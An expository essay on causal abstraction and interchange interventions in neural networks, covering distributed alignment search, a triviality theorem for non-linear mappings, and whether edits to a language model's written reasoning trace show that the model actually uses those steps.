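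The score can mislead. Another circuit from Geiger, Harding and Icard solves the same puzzle with a gate D₁ that compares the first pair and a gate D₂ that works out the final answer from all four inputs. The output copies D₂, and nothing uses D₁. If we test whether D₁ corresponds to B₁ by swapping in D₁'s value from another input, the output never changes. Under the algorithm, the output should change whenever the first pair matches in one input but not in the other, which is true of half of all possible swaps. So D₁ scores 50% even though it has no effect on the output. It would score 0% if we tried only swaps that should change the answer, and 100% if we tried only swaps that shouldn't.

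A score of 100% is therefore good evidence only if many of the swaps should have changed the answer. Even then, it shows only that the network behaves like the algorithm under those swaps, on those inputs, with that mapping. Other algorithms may score 100% too. For example, any network that solves the puzzle scores 100% against an algorithm that computes the answer directly from the four inputs, because that algorithm has no middle steps to swap.

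The meaning of a 50% score depends on the task. In a yes-or-no puzzle, a part that the network doesn't use can easily score 50%. In multiplication, an unused part would score close to 0%, because changing a partial product almost always changes the sum. A score of 50% there would be strong evidence that the network uses the part at least some of the time. The network might follow the algorithm on half the problems and recall the answer on the rest. We would have to look at the individual cases to find out.

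A score of 0% is evidence against the algorithm only under that mapping. The network might still carry out the algorithm using other units, or we might have misread the output. If we counted a positive Y as a yes, the hand-made network would fail every swap, even though the network itself would be unchanged.

Interchange intervention accuracy is one of many possible scores. To define a score, a researcher chooses how to measure the difference between two results, how much weight to give each intervention, and whether to report the average or another summary, such as the worst case. An average can look good even if the network does something entirely different on a few rare inputs.

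A more basic problem with probes is that they can find information the circuit never uses. For example, a probe for whether the first pair matches would read the answer off D₁ perfectly. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) make the same objection in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, using a simple network of their own. They argue that probes find only correlations, while a swap shows whether the network uses what it stores.

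They also tried swaps on networks trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The test used awkward sentences such as "every baker eats no bread". A model based on BERT, an early transformer, got 88% right, and an older kind of network got 46%. The team hypothesized an algorithm that first compares matching phrases in the two sentences and then combines the results. Swaps showed that the BERT-based model partly followed this algorithm, while the weaker network showed no sign of it. In practice, work on large networks usually looks for partial matches like this, known as approximate causal abstraction, according to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024).

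### What this adds to Chalmers's account

Geiger, Harding and Icard see their condition as in the spirit of Chalmers's account, on which a system implements a computation by mirroring its causal structure. We can rewrite a combinatorial-state automaton as a causal model by making each value on its list a variable. But Chalmers requires the system to go to the right next state from every combination of values, while causal abstraction requires a match only under a stated set of interventions. Their condition is therefore easier to meet. It also makes a claim of implementation more precise, because the interventions it covers are stated and a partial match can be scored, whereas on Chalmers's account a system either implements a computation or doesn't.

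The theory also partly answers Sprevak's complaint that nobody has explained what makes two parts independent. It requires interventions on different variables to have the same result in either order, and a second intervention on the same variable to override the first. Two parts can meet this requirement even if they occupy the same space, as radio signals at different frequencies can.

The matching condition leaves open which mappings to allow. Geiger, Harding and Icard let researchers redescribe a system's variables before matching them to the algorithm's, as long as the new description loses no information. This allows even the circuit that never uses D₁ to match. The final answer is 1 exactly when B₁ and B₂ are equal, so we can work out B₂ from D₁ and D₂. It is 1 exactly when D₁ = D₂. We can therefore describe the circuit as containing B₁ and B₂. To "set B₁ to 0", we fix D₁ at 0 and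 rewire D₂ so that it computes whether the second pair differs. With operations like these, the circuit meets the matching condition perfectly.

Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to accept that the circuit implements the three-gate algorithm, but they don't think this explains much. They say a good explanation should predict what a system will do in new cases. For example, if a child solves the puzzle with shapes and faces by comparing each pair, we would expect the child to solve it with up and down arrows too. They present the matching condition as necessary for implementation, and they expect the right limits on mappings to depend on the system and on what we want to explain.

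Being this permissive would be a mistake for written reasoning. The circuit works like a model that writes down a step but gets its answer some other way. If rewiring the rest of the circuit counts as changing D₁, we can't distinguish a step the model uses from one it only writes down. A test of a trace should change the step and let everything else run as usual. It is harder to say what a fair mapping is inside trained networks, because they seldom store each value in a separate set of units.

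### A trace as a causal model

With a trace, we can read much of the mapping from the text. When a model works out 17 × 24 by writing 340 + 68 = 408, the obvious reading is that the token 340 stands for the value 340. We chose this reading before running any test, and we can apply it without knowing anything about the hidden states.

To test a network, Geiger, Lu and colleagues write the hypothesis as a causal model, choose the parts of the network that might correspond to the model's variables, and swap the values of those parts between inputs. Their example is a network that adds three numbers, perhaps by adding the first two and then the third. Given 1, 2 and 3, it outputs 6. If the hypothesis is right and we replace the first partial sum with the one from 4, 5 and 6, which is 4 + 5 = 9, the network should output 9 + 3 = 12.

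The same method works for the multiplication. The question supplies two numbers, and the trace becomes three variables:

P = the first number × the tens of the second (17 × 20 = 340)

R = the first number × the units of the second (17 × 4 = 68)

S = P + R (408).

Arrows run from the question to P and R, and from P and R to S. We use 23 × 31 as the source, with the trace 690 + 23 = 713. If we replace 340 with 690 in the first trace and let the model continue, the hypothesis predicts 690 + 68 = 758.

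We could also leave the text unchanged and copy the hidden states at the token 690 into the position of 340. This is a different test, because those hidden states may hold more than the written number. If they already contain the answer to 23 × 31, the model may write 713. Editing the text is the better test of whether the model uses the written step, because the network then computes new hidden states from the edited token. In either test, we should have the model always pick its top-scoring token, or compare probabilities, because a sampled answer may change by chance.

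The hypothesis also says that there is no arrow directly from the question to S. To test this, we can keep "340 + 68 =" and change the question to 23 × 31. If the hypothesis is right, the model should still write 408. If it writes 713, it has used the question directly. A transformer can always do that, but this alone doesn't refute the hypothesis because, as Geiger, Lu and colleagues point out, an abstraction can have far fewer arrows than the network has connections. The test is whether changing the question changes S when P and R are held fixed.

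Some of the claims about traces can now be stated more exactly. The claim that the written steps depend on one another as the text presents means that the arrows between them are right. The claim that the trace leaves out nothing important means that no important variable or arrow is missing. For instance, a remark that a colleague got 408 would be a missing variable if it has its own arrow to S.

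These tests have a weakness similar to that of setting both H₁ and H₂ to 1. The model would hardly ever produce the working for 17 × 24 after a question about 23 × 31. If it responds to the mismatch by starting again, we learn that it can check its working against the question, but perhaps not that it does so when nothing is wrong. Taking 690 from a real trace helps, because the model does write that number, but the edited trace as a whole is still unusual.

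Another difficulty is that traces in ordinary prose rarely show which steps depend on which. If a model writes two observations and then "so the answer is B", the conclusion may rest on both of them or only on the second. These two readings are different causal models, and they predict different results when we change the first observation. The experimenter has to choose one, and if its prediction fails, the experimenter may have misread the trace.

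## Do the tests work when a computation is spread over many units?

In the hand-made network for the equality puzzle, two units held the result for the first pair of objects and two others held the result for the second. Trained networks rarely keep each value in its own set of units, and when they don't, it isn't obvious what an interchange intervention should copy.

### Patterns instead of single units

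Connectionists, who model the mind with neural networks, studied this problem in the 1980s. Geoffrey Hinton, Paul Smolensky and others described distributed encoding, in which a network stores a concept as a pattern of activity over many units and each unit takes part in many patterns. We can picture a layer's activity as a point in a space with one axis for each unit. A quantity encoded by a pattern lies along a direction that combines several axes, rather than along a single unit's axis.

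According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, one of the main lessons of that research is that ordinary training tends to produce overlapping patterns. Training makes many small changes to a network's weights, each meant to bring its outputs closer to the right ones. Each layer takes weighted sums of the units below it, so it can use a value spread over several units as easily as a value held in one, and training does little to make each unit carry a single meaning. It has some effect of this kind, because steps such as replacing negative numbers with 0 act on one unit at a time. Researchers do sometimes find a single unit with a clear meaning.

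Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example with two units. The network takes two inputs, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and should answer "true" only if both are true:

H₁ = 0.94X₁ − 0.34X₂

H₂ = 0.34X₁ + 0.94X₂

O = H₁ + H₂ − 1.8.

The network answers "true" if O is above 0, which happens only when both inputs are 1. Suppose we guess that H₁ stands for the first input and H₂ for the second. We take "false, true" as the base and "true, true" as the source. Copying the first input's value from the source to the base gives the algorithm two trues, so it answers "true". But copying H₁ from the source gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network answers "false".

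The guess was wrong because the weights mix the two inputs by rotating them 20 degrees (0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20°). Rotating back gives Y₁ = 0.94H₁ + 0.34H₂ and Y₂ = 0.94H₂ − 0.34H₁, which equal X₁ and X₂. If we copy Y₁ instead and then convert back to H₁ and H₂, H₁ is 0.60, H₂ is 1.28 and O is 0.08, so the network answers "true". Every other swap works too.

### Searching for a rotation

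For larger layers, Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search. The experimenter chooses a layer and the number of directions for each step of the algorithm. The search keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts only the rotation, in small changes that bring the network's answers after a swap closer to the algorithm's. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains that some directions can be left over for activity that plays no part in the algorithm. A later version, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many directions each step needs.

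Geiger, Wu and colleagues used the search to look for the three-gate algorithm in a network that had learned the equality puzzle perfectly. In the first layer, the best match among groups of neighbouring units scored 60%, the unit-by-unit mapping closest to the learned rotation scored 73%, and the rotation itself scored 100%. Even a part that the network doesn't use can score 50% on this puzzle, so the first two scores alone would have made it look as if the network barely followed the algorithm.

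A perfect score can still be misleading. The team also studied BERT after training it to judge sentence pairs that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". The search found a group of directions that seemed to represent whether one word implies the other, and this group scored 100%. But a second search split the same group into one part for each word, with a score of about 97%. The network had stored the two words side by side. Copying both words also copies any relation that later layers will work out from them, so the swap couldn't show that the network had already worked it out. In the equality network, the same check failed to split the result for the first pair into its objects, which is better evidence that the network had compared them.

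The team also tested the search on networks with random weights, which answered the puzzle no better than chance. The search couldn't raise the score in small networks, but it could in layers far larger than the input.

### A result that exists only as a relation

Rotation doesn't help with the second circuit from Geiger, Harding and Icard. In that circuit, D₁ compares the first pair, D₂ gives the final answer, and the output C copies D₂. D₁ holds B₁, but no gate holds B₂, the result for the second pair. B₂ exists only as a relation between D₁ and D₂, and is 1 if they are equal and 0 otherwise.

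Suppose the input is 1, 0, 1, 1, so the first pair differs and the second matches. We want to change B₁ to 1 and leave B₂ as it is.

| | D₁ | D₂ | B₁ | B₂ | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Set D₁ to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Set D₁ and D₂ to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Setting D₁ alone also flips B₂, although nobody touched the second pair. To change B₁ by itself, we have to flip both gates together.

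For a recipe to work on every input, D₂ must be 1 exactly when B₁ and B₂ are equal. To set B₁ to 1, we fix D₁ at 1 and rewire D₂ to give 1 when the second pair matches. To set B₁ to 0, we fix D₁ at 0 and rewire D₂ to give 1 when the second pair differs. Geiger, Harding and Icard give the first recipe as the way to set B₁ to 0, which seems to be a mistake. To set B₂ without changing B₁, we leave D₁ alone and make D₂ depend only on the first pair. If we want B₂ to be 1, D₂ should give 1 when that pair matches. If we want B₂ to be 0, D₂ should give 1 when that pair differs.

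Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, find the same effect with two variables. They replace one variable with a record of whether the two differ. Setting the replaced variable to 0 then means copying the remaining variable into that record. They also prove that when each concept has its own block of variables, a redescription is always safe if it recodes each block internally and at most moves the block's variables to new places. A redescription that mixes blocks in any other way will spoil at least one possible abstraction, though it may preserve the one a researcher cares about.

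### A triviality theorem

If researchers may use any redescription they like, the matching condition rules out almost nothing. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that, for any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions, there is a mapping under which the two agree after every interchange intervention. The assumptions are:

1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, as finite strings of text can.
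2. No two inputs produce the same hidden state at any layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that would lead to it.
4. The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in order, with a unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answers.

None of these requires the network to work anything like the algorithm. The proof treats a layer's activity as a set of real numbers, and the multiplication 17 × 24 shows how it works. Suppose a network recalls 408 from memory, and we want to show that it adds the partial products 340 and 68.

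We redescribe the layer so that each new coordinate takes a different value for every question, which means we can identify the question from any single coordinate. We let one coordinate stand for the first partial product and another for the second. To read the first partial product, we use its coordinate's value to look up the question, then multiply 17 by 20 ourselves.

Next, we copy the first coordinate from a run on 23 × 31. The algorithm now has 690 + 68, so the network should answer 758. No ordinary run produces this combination of coordinates, so we can match it to any unused hidden state from which the network goes on to write 758. By the third assumption such a state exists, and we never run out of them, because uncountably many hidden states lead to any given answer and there are only countably many combinations.

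The network passes every test, but all the addition happens in our mapping. This is close to the loophole that Chalmers found, in which every part of a system keeps a full record of every other part. He could reply that such records soon become too large for any physical system. Here, though, a single real number can hold the whole record because it has infinitely many digits. Numbers in a computer have finitely many digits, so the proof doesn't strictly apply to the networks people run. Experiments would have to show whether anyone can find such a mapping for these networks.

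### Which mappings could be learned?

Sutter and colleagues compared unit-by-unit, linear (rotations and reflections), and non-linear mappings. They trained a reversible network for the non-linear mapping. They tested three algorithms on an equality network with 16 units per layer. One compares both pairs before combining the results, one compares only the left pair as a separate step, and one copies the first object and does everything else at the end.

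Linear mappings gave much the same pattern as in the earlier study, with scores for the first two algorithms falling sharply by the third layer. With non-linear mappings, both algorithms scored close to 100% in every layer. The third algorithm stayed near 50% with every kind of mapping.

Geiger, Harding and Icard write that even reversible networks with many layers couldn't learn these mappings, but that is true only for the third algorithm. Sutter and colleagues looked into why the reversible network failed on that one. It scored over 99% on its training examples when there were 1,000 of them, but no more than 55% when there were 1.28 million. The hidden states did seem to contain the needed information, since no two of the 1.28 million inputs gave the same hidden state. But inputs with the same two comparison results gave hidden states that were extremely close together, and the reversible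 network probably couldn't separate them.

The results for untrained networks are more worrying. The equality network answers at random before training, yet the most complex mapping still matched it, on more than 80% of new swaps, to the algorithm that compares both pairs.

The team then tested Pythia, a family of small language models, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm first works out the order in which the names appear and then picks the name to write. Of the four model sizes tested, only the two largest, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. But with random weights, all four matched the algorithm perfectly under a non-linear mapping. The largest model started to learn the task at around training step 3,000, yet an eight-layer mapping scored nearly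 100% at every stage, including before training began.

These tests used new sentences but reused names from training. When the team used different names for training and testing, the random model's mapping failed. For the trained model, the non-linear mapping still scored 100%, and a linear one did reasonably well. The random model's mapping had apparently learned something about particular names, so a high score on new sentences wasn't enough to show that the model followed the algorithm.

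In another experiment, the right answer was known because Sutter and colleagues had trained each network to follow one of two algorithms for the same logical task. They then tested each network against both. Linear mappings scored about 100% for the algorithm the network had been trained to use. For the other algorithm, they scored about 75% in networks trained on the first and 65% in networks trained on the second. With non-linear mappings, the difference almost disappeared. This is a good argument for simple mappings, but the test favoured them because the training had forced the networks to keep each step in its own units.

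### Which mappings should count?

The most common response is to allow only linear mappings, which would exclude the second circuit. C copies D₂, and a swap along two separate directions adds two separate contributions to D₂. The answer should be yes when B₁ and B₂ agree and no when they don't, but a threshold on a sum can't separate those cases. If "low plus low" and "high plus high" both exceed the threshold, at least one of the two mixed sums must exceed it too, because the mixed sums add up to the same total as the matching ones. This limitation may also explain why linear scores fall in the later layers of the equality network, where the network has probably already combined the two results.

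Linear mappings also tracked the Pythia model's abilities better, coming close to a perfect score only once training was complete. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) sets a still tighter limit in its definition of a representation, using linear maps that never lengthen a vector.

But this answer assumes that networks store things linearly, which is part of what researchers want to find out. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that store each symbol in a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the vector's length. A linear search could miss a step stored this way. They knew of no pretrained large language model that stores a step of an algorithm non-linearly, but researchers who search mainly with linear tools are unlikely to find one. A linear mapping can also appear to find a step that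 the network doesn't compute. Sutter and colleagues found that linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that the mapping had learned part of the task.

A more flexible approach is to allow complex mappings but penalize their complexity. As the largest Pythia model trained, increasingly simple mappings were enough for a perfect score, and that trend seems more informative than any single score. It is hard to decide how much extra accuracy should justify an extra layer in the mapping. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers had the same argument about probes and never settled it.

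We could instead require a mapping to predict what the network will do with new kinds of input. The test with new names did this, and the mapping for the random model failed. Geiger, Harding and Icard favour this approach when the aim is explanation. They cite work in which linear mappings helped to predict how a model would handle variants of a task, such as comparing prices in another currency. But someone has to decide how new the inputs must be, and a network that does follow an algorithm, but only on familiar inputs, would fail. The test also doesn't always pick out one mapping, since the linear and non-linear mappings both held up fairly well on the trained Pythia model. Even with one kind of mapping, the match may not be unique. According to Sutter and colleagues, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) showed that several algorithms can match one network, and that one algorithm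 can match several parts of it.

Philosophers who think that computation requires representation can also ask for independent grounds for saying what a state represents. Geiger, Harding and Icard list three conditions: the state must carry information about something, the system must use that information, and the state must be able to misrepresent that thing. If we could apply these conditions without a mapping, they would give us a reason to reject contrived mappings. But we usually decide what a state in a middle step represents from its role in the computation, and we need a mapping to know that role. The third condition raises a similar problem. If a network makes a mistake on one input, a more complicated algorithm with that mistake built in will match the network perfectly, so we can call it a mistake only if we already prefer the simpler algorithm.

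Finally, one can accept the theorem and say, as Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to, that a network implements any algorithm that some mapping fits. We can use the mapping, at least in principle, to control the network in the algorithm's terms. They add that a true claim of this kind won't always explain much. This position is consistent, but it makes "the model implements these steps" almost uninformative about a particular model, and the interesting disagreements all become disagreements about explanation. For someone testing a trained network, the best evidence available is probably a simple mapping that also works on new kinds of input.

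### Does the meaning of the words fix the mapping?

The theorem depends on our freedom to decide what an unusual combination of values corresponds to. A written trace has an advantage over hidden states here because its symbols already have meanings. If we change 340 + 68 to 350 + 68 in a trace, then by ordinary arithmetic, the sum should be 418. If the model writes 408, we can't keep the hypothesis by reinterpreting the edited line. The symbols also have the same meanings in every other multiplication, including ones nobody has tried.

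This protects only tests on the text. If we copy the hidden states at the token 340 instead of editing the token, we again have to choose a mapping. We are also still assuming that the model uses words with their ordinary meanings. It could use "340" only as a cue for recalling an answer, or pass information through its choice between "so" and "therefore". A failed test counts against the ordinary reading, but not against every possible code. If a researcher may propose any code after seeing the results, the triviality problem returns, because some code will fit almost anything.

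Even with the ordinary meanings fixed, a quantity can be spread over several written steps. Suppose a model has to add a 20-minute walk to a 45-minute train ride, and it writes:

"Leave home at 9:00. Board the train at 9:20. Arrive at 10:05."

It then answers that the journey takes 65 minutes. The 20-minute walk and the 45-minute train ride appear in the trace only as differences between times. If an experimenter tries to lengthen the walk by changing only 9:20 to 9:30, the walk becomes ten minutes longer and the train ride ten minutes shorter. The model still answers 65, and the experimenter could wrongly conclude that the walk doesn't matter. To change only the walk, the experimenter must also change 10:05 to 10:15, and a model that uses the written times will then answer 75.

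This example is a verbal version of the second circuit. Replacing "9:20" with "twenty past nine" recodes a single step, which is harmless if the model can interpret both forms. Replacing clock times with durations mixes the steps, so changing one duration changes several times.

Letting the model rewrite everything after the edit often solves this. If the edited trace gives a boarding time of 9:30 and a 45-minute ride, the model will write 10:15 by itself. Rewriting won't help when the quantity is spread over lines that all come earlier. For example, a trace might contain six remarks that each slightly favour option B. Deleting any one of them may leave the answer unchanged, even if the model chose B because of all six.

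When a computation is spread over several steps, the experimenter has to change those steps together, and even a ten-step trace has 1,023 possible groups to change. Trying groups until the answer changes as predicted would be fitting the mapping to the result. The experimenter therefore has to choose the group before running the test, based on what the steps mean.

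## What if another route would have given the same answer?

Even a well-chosen change to a trace can leave the answer as it was, because the model may have a second way of reaching it. Suppose a model writes 340 + 68 when asked for 17 × 24, and training has also left the product in its memory. It will answer 408 if it can either add the written numbers or recall the product:

| Written sum is there | Product is in memory | Model answers 408 |
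|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes |
| yes | no | yes |
| no | yes | yes |
| no | no | no |

If both are available and we delete the written sum, we move from the first row to the third, and the answer stays the same. It would be natural to conclude that the addition did nothing. But the model could have been doing any of these things in the original run:

- It added and recalled at the same time, and either would have been enough. This is overdetermination.
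- It added, and would have recalled the product only if there had been nothing to add. This is preemption, with memory as the backup.
- It recalled the product, and would have added only if its memory had failed. This is preemption too, but with addition as the backup.

The table and the result of the deletion are the same in every case, but addition really did nothing only in the case where it was the backup.

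### Machinery that never moves

On Chalmers's account of implementation, unused rules count too, so a backup that never acts can determine which computation a system performs, even though it may seem irrelevant to what happened. Maudlin's *Computation and Consciousness* (1989) describes an imaginary machine meant to show that idle parts can't make this kind of difference to conscious experience.

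He starts with Klara, a clockwork computer whose memory is a row of water troughs, each either full or empty. Suppose that running a certain program on a certain pattern of troughs gives Klara a toothache, which is possible if a computational theory of consciousness is true. We know which troughs she will visit during that run, so we can put them in the order of her visits, using pipes to link troughs that stand for the same place in memory. A simple arm that moves from left to right can then fill and empty them just as Klara would. The arm would make the same movements whatever the troughs contained, so it isn't computing anything interesting and, on a computational theory, shouldn't have a toothache.

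Maudlin then puts a float in each trough and chains each float to a spare copy of Klara. A wooden block between the gears holds each copy still, in the state Klara would have reached by that point. If a trough doesn't contain what it should, its float moves, the chain pulls out the block, and that copy of Klara takes over from the arm. Maudlin calls the whole machine Olympia. It follows the program correctly from any starting pattern, so it meets the counterfactual requirement. But on the original pattern no float moves, so every copy of Klara stays still and the arm carries out the whole run.

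A computational theory then implies that Olympia has a toothache and the arm alone doesn't, although the same things happen in both. Maudlin makes the difference even smaller by hanging a thin piece of metal between the motionless gears of each copy. The metal touches nothing, but it would jam the gears if they started to turn. Olympia could then no longer follow the program from other starting patterns, so according to the theory its toothache should vanish. Maudlin rejects this because he thinks a conscious state depends only on what is physically happening at the time. He compares it to a pinball table, where removing pins that the ball never touches doesn't change its path, although those pins would have mattered if the ball had started differently.

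Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, reaches a similar conclusion by deleting parts of a robot's program. The robot looks at a red square and keeps reporting its colour. Its input never changes, so it always takes the same branches. Bishop deletes the unused branches one at a time until only a fixed sequence of states is left. If counterfactuals matter to experience, the robot must stop seeing bright red at some point, even though each deletion removes only states it would never have entered.

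According to Bishop, Chalmers objects that the final robot has lost its sensitivity to input and runs like a clockwork toy. Bishop replies that damage could also make the original robot insensitive to input. If the link from its camera broke and its image memory kept showing a red square, it would report red whatever was in front of it, and he doesn't think its experience would change. Unlike the stripped-down robot, though, the damaged one would still respond if someone changed the picture in its memory.

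In his reply to Putnam, Chalmers had already distinguished an automaton from the sequence of states it goes through on one run. Bishop's last robot reproduces the sequence but not the automaton. *Conscious Computations* makes a related complaint that Maudlin confuses an algorithm for computing a function with the actual computations.

Klein's (2008) *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem* changes the account of implementation instead. On his view, the activity of computing depends only on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that does the computing. The extra structure isn't needed, and a system can implement a program on some inputs without implementing it on all of them. This idea is useful for written reasoning, whether or not it works for experiences like toothaches. A model might work out 17 × 24 by adding the written products but recall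 12 × 12 from memory. On Klein's account, recalling 12 × 12 needn't count against the claim that the model computed 17 × 24 through the written steps.

### What a model can do and what it did

Maudlin's argument assumes that consciousness depends on what is going on at the time. This seems plausible for a toothache, which happens at a particular time. But which program a machine is running depends partly on what it would do with other inputs, and idle parts affect that. Maudlin accepts that intelligence, being more of a capacity, could more easily depend on unused parts, though he still finds it odd that moving some metal a few centimetres could turn an intelligent solution into a stupid one. Someone could agree with him about toothaches and still say that Olympia runs the program partly because of the copies of Klara.

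What produced a particular result is a separate question. On the original pattern, the arm, not the copies of Klara, filled the troughs. Similarly, a model may be able to add the written products without having done so this time.

This reveals a weakness in tests that edit the trace. Imagine a model built like Olympia. It recalls 408 when the written products are the expected ones, and uses an adding circuit when they aren't. If we change 340 to 350, it writes 418, and it gets the sum right for any other number too. It passes every such test, even though it didn't add anything in the original run. This matters in practice, because editing a trace seems to have changed a model's route in an arithmetic study described in a later section.

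Maudlin's closing remarks suggest a stricter requirement, that the system's physical activity should directly support the counterfactuals. For the multiplication, the circuit that writes 418 after the edit would have to be the same one that wrote 408 before it. Editing the text can't show whether it is, so we would have to look at the network's internal activity in both runs.

### Which route caused the answer?

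Theories of actual causation are about what caused a particular event, rather than what generally causes what. David Lewis's theory, summarised in Mueller's *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024), starts from counterfactual dependence. An event depends on a cause if it would have happened with the cause and wouldn't have happened without it. In the first row of the table, the answer depends on neither the written sum nor the memory.

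Lewis later said that dependence is enough for causation but not necessary, since a chain of dependences from cause to effect is also enough. This can handle cases where a backup shuts down before the answer is produced. Suppose the model starts adding, and this permanently turns off recall. The answer then depends on the adding, because nothing can replace it, and the adding depends on the written sum. This chain makes the written sum a cause of the answer.

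The chain breaks if both routes run to the end, because the answer never depends on either one. Mueller uses an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which two children throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. It is hard to see what caused the bottle to break if neither rock did.

Following a chain of dependence can also lead us to count an event as a cause when it didn't help produce the result. In another of Hall's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived if there had been no boulder. A trace can have the same structure. For example, a model might write 340 + 78, notice that 17 × 4 is 68, correct the line and answer 408. The answer depended on the correction, and the correction depended on the slip, but the slip didn't help the model reach 408. Lewis wanted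 causation to carry through such chains, but Mueller thinks it does so only under certain conditions. One set of sufficient conditions, from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, requires the middle step to lie on every causal path from the first event to the last. A written step rarely lies on every path, because the model can still use the question and its hidden states.

Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a different test that lets us hold parts of the system at their actual values. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) states Halpern's most recent version. In that version, a set of variables caused an outcome if the outcome occurred, changing those variables while holding some others at their actual values would have prevented it, and no smaller set passes the same test.

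To apply this to the multiplication, let T be 1 if the written sum is there, M be 1 if the product is in memory, R be 1 if the model recalls it, and A be 1 if the model answers 408. The two cases in which the model adds are then:

Both routes run: R = M, and A = T or R

Memory stands by: R = M and not T, and A = T or R.

In the actual run, T and M are both 1. If the memory is only a backup and goes unused, R is 0. Removing the written sum while holding R at 0 changes A to 0, so the written sum is a cause. Removing the product from memory doesn't change A, so the memory is not a cause. If both routes run, R is 1, and removing the written sum while holding R at 1 leaves A at 1. The answer changes only if we change T and R together, so the test counts them as parts of one joint cause. Both results seem right.

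But they depend on having R in the model. If we leave it out and write A = T or M, the two cases look identical, and an idle memory counts as part of the cause. So we have to find out whether the recall route was active before the theory can give the right verdict.

Even with a complete model, different versions of the test give different answers. In Dyrkolbotn's example, Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison, Julie gives him a whole one, and Bob dies. Under the first two Halpern–Pearl definitions, Jane is a cause. Under the latest one, she isn't if Julie could have given no poison, because removing Julie's dose would be enough to save Bob. But if Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose, saving Bob would also require removing Jane's, so Jane is part of the cause. Dyrkolbotn sees no good reason why Jane's role should depend on what Julie could have done.

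The same problem can come up with a trace. Suppose a model already leans towards option B strongly enough to choose it before writing anything, and the trace then adds half as much support again. Under the latest definition, the trace isn't a cause if we can remove the initial leaning completely, but it is part of the cause if we can only halve the leaning. Dyrkolbotn prefers to count anything that contributes as a cause, and argues that we shouldn't say something was preempted without independent evidence. By that standard, a trace may have been a cause even if deleting it leaves the answer unchanged.

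### Backups inside networks

Researchers commonly look for the parts of a network that matter by removing them one at a time and measuring the change in the output. Mueller argues that this systematically misses redundant parts. Suppose two neurons feed a third, and either alone is enough to raise its activation almost to the maximum. Removing one hardly changes anything, so a search that tests them separately may find neither. It helps to measure the probability of an answer rather than only which answer the model gives, and this fits Lewis's later proposal that a cause only has to influence how or when something happens. But the change in probability can still be too small to notice, and researchers usually discard parts whose effect falls below some threshold.

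Broken chains also hide parts of a computation. Earlier work had found the parts of the model Pythia-70M that help it predict "4" after a numbered list reaches 3. One part, in an attention layer, represented the general idea of succession, but nothing earlier in the model seemed to activate it, because the search had kept only parts that affected the final prediction. Mueller searched instead for parts that affected the succession part, and found detectors for particular numbers, which fed detectors for number sequences, which in turn fed detectors for increasing sequences. These explained how the model had recognised the pattern.

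Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Networks contain a lot of redundancy, but parts that promote the same output usually add to each other's effects, so removing one makes a measurable difference. The evidence for preemption was better. In 2022, researchers studied how GPT-2 Small chooses between names in sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. Certain attention heads, which are separate units within an attention layer, move the right name into the answer. When the researchers disabled these heads, other heads partly replaced them. The researchers suspected that this came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network.

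In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same kind of compensation in a seven-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout. For each of 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", they replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts. They then measured how much every layer contributed to the score of the model's preferred next word. In one example, layer 20 contributed more when they disabled attention layer 18.

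The effect was strongest at the middle layers, where changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the lost score. Some of this compensation came from other attention layers. The rest came from late MLP layers that normally lower the preferred word's score, and that lowered it less once it had fallen. It is unclear why training would produce this, since nobody disables layers in normal use. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may occasionally break parts of a network by accident, which would favour networks that can compensate, but they call this conjecture.

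They illustrate self-repair with a simple formula. Let u be the input, x a component that normally equals u, and y the output:

y = x + f, where f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise.

Normally y is u + 0. If we set x to 0, y becomes 0 + u, which is the same. Here f is a backup that activates only when x fails, just as recall does when the addition fails.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that much of what looks like self-repair doesn't involve an inactive backup. Suppose a component adds 10 points to an answer's score, and a later part responds by subtracting 7. If we remove the component, the later part stops subtracting, so the score falls by 3 instead of 10. The network seems to have repaired 70% of the damage, but the later part was already active and was lowering the answer's score. Ahmad and colleagues call such a part a counterweight. The late MLP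 layers that McGrath and colleagues described already fit this description.

The researchers varied the signal gradually, instead of just removing it, to distinguish a counterweight from a backup. They had four models judge statements true or false. The models came from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families and had seven to nine billion parameters. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in what it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons carried between 52.7% and 56.6% of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers set these core neurons to different "doses", where +1 is a neuron's normal value for the statement, −1 is its value for the partner, and 0 is halfway between.

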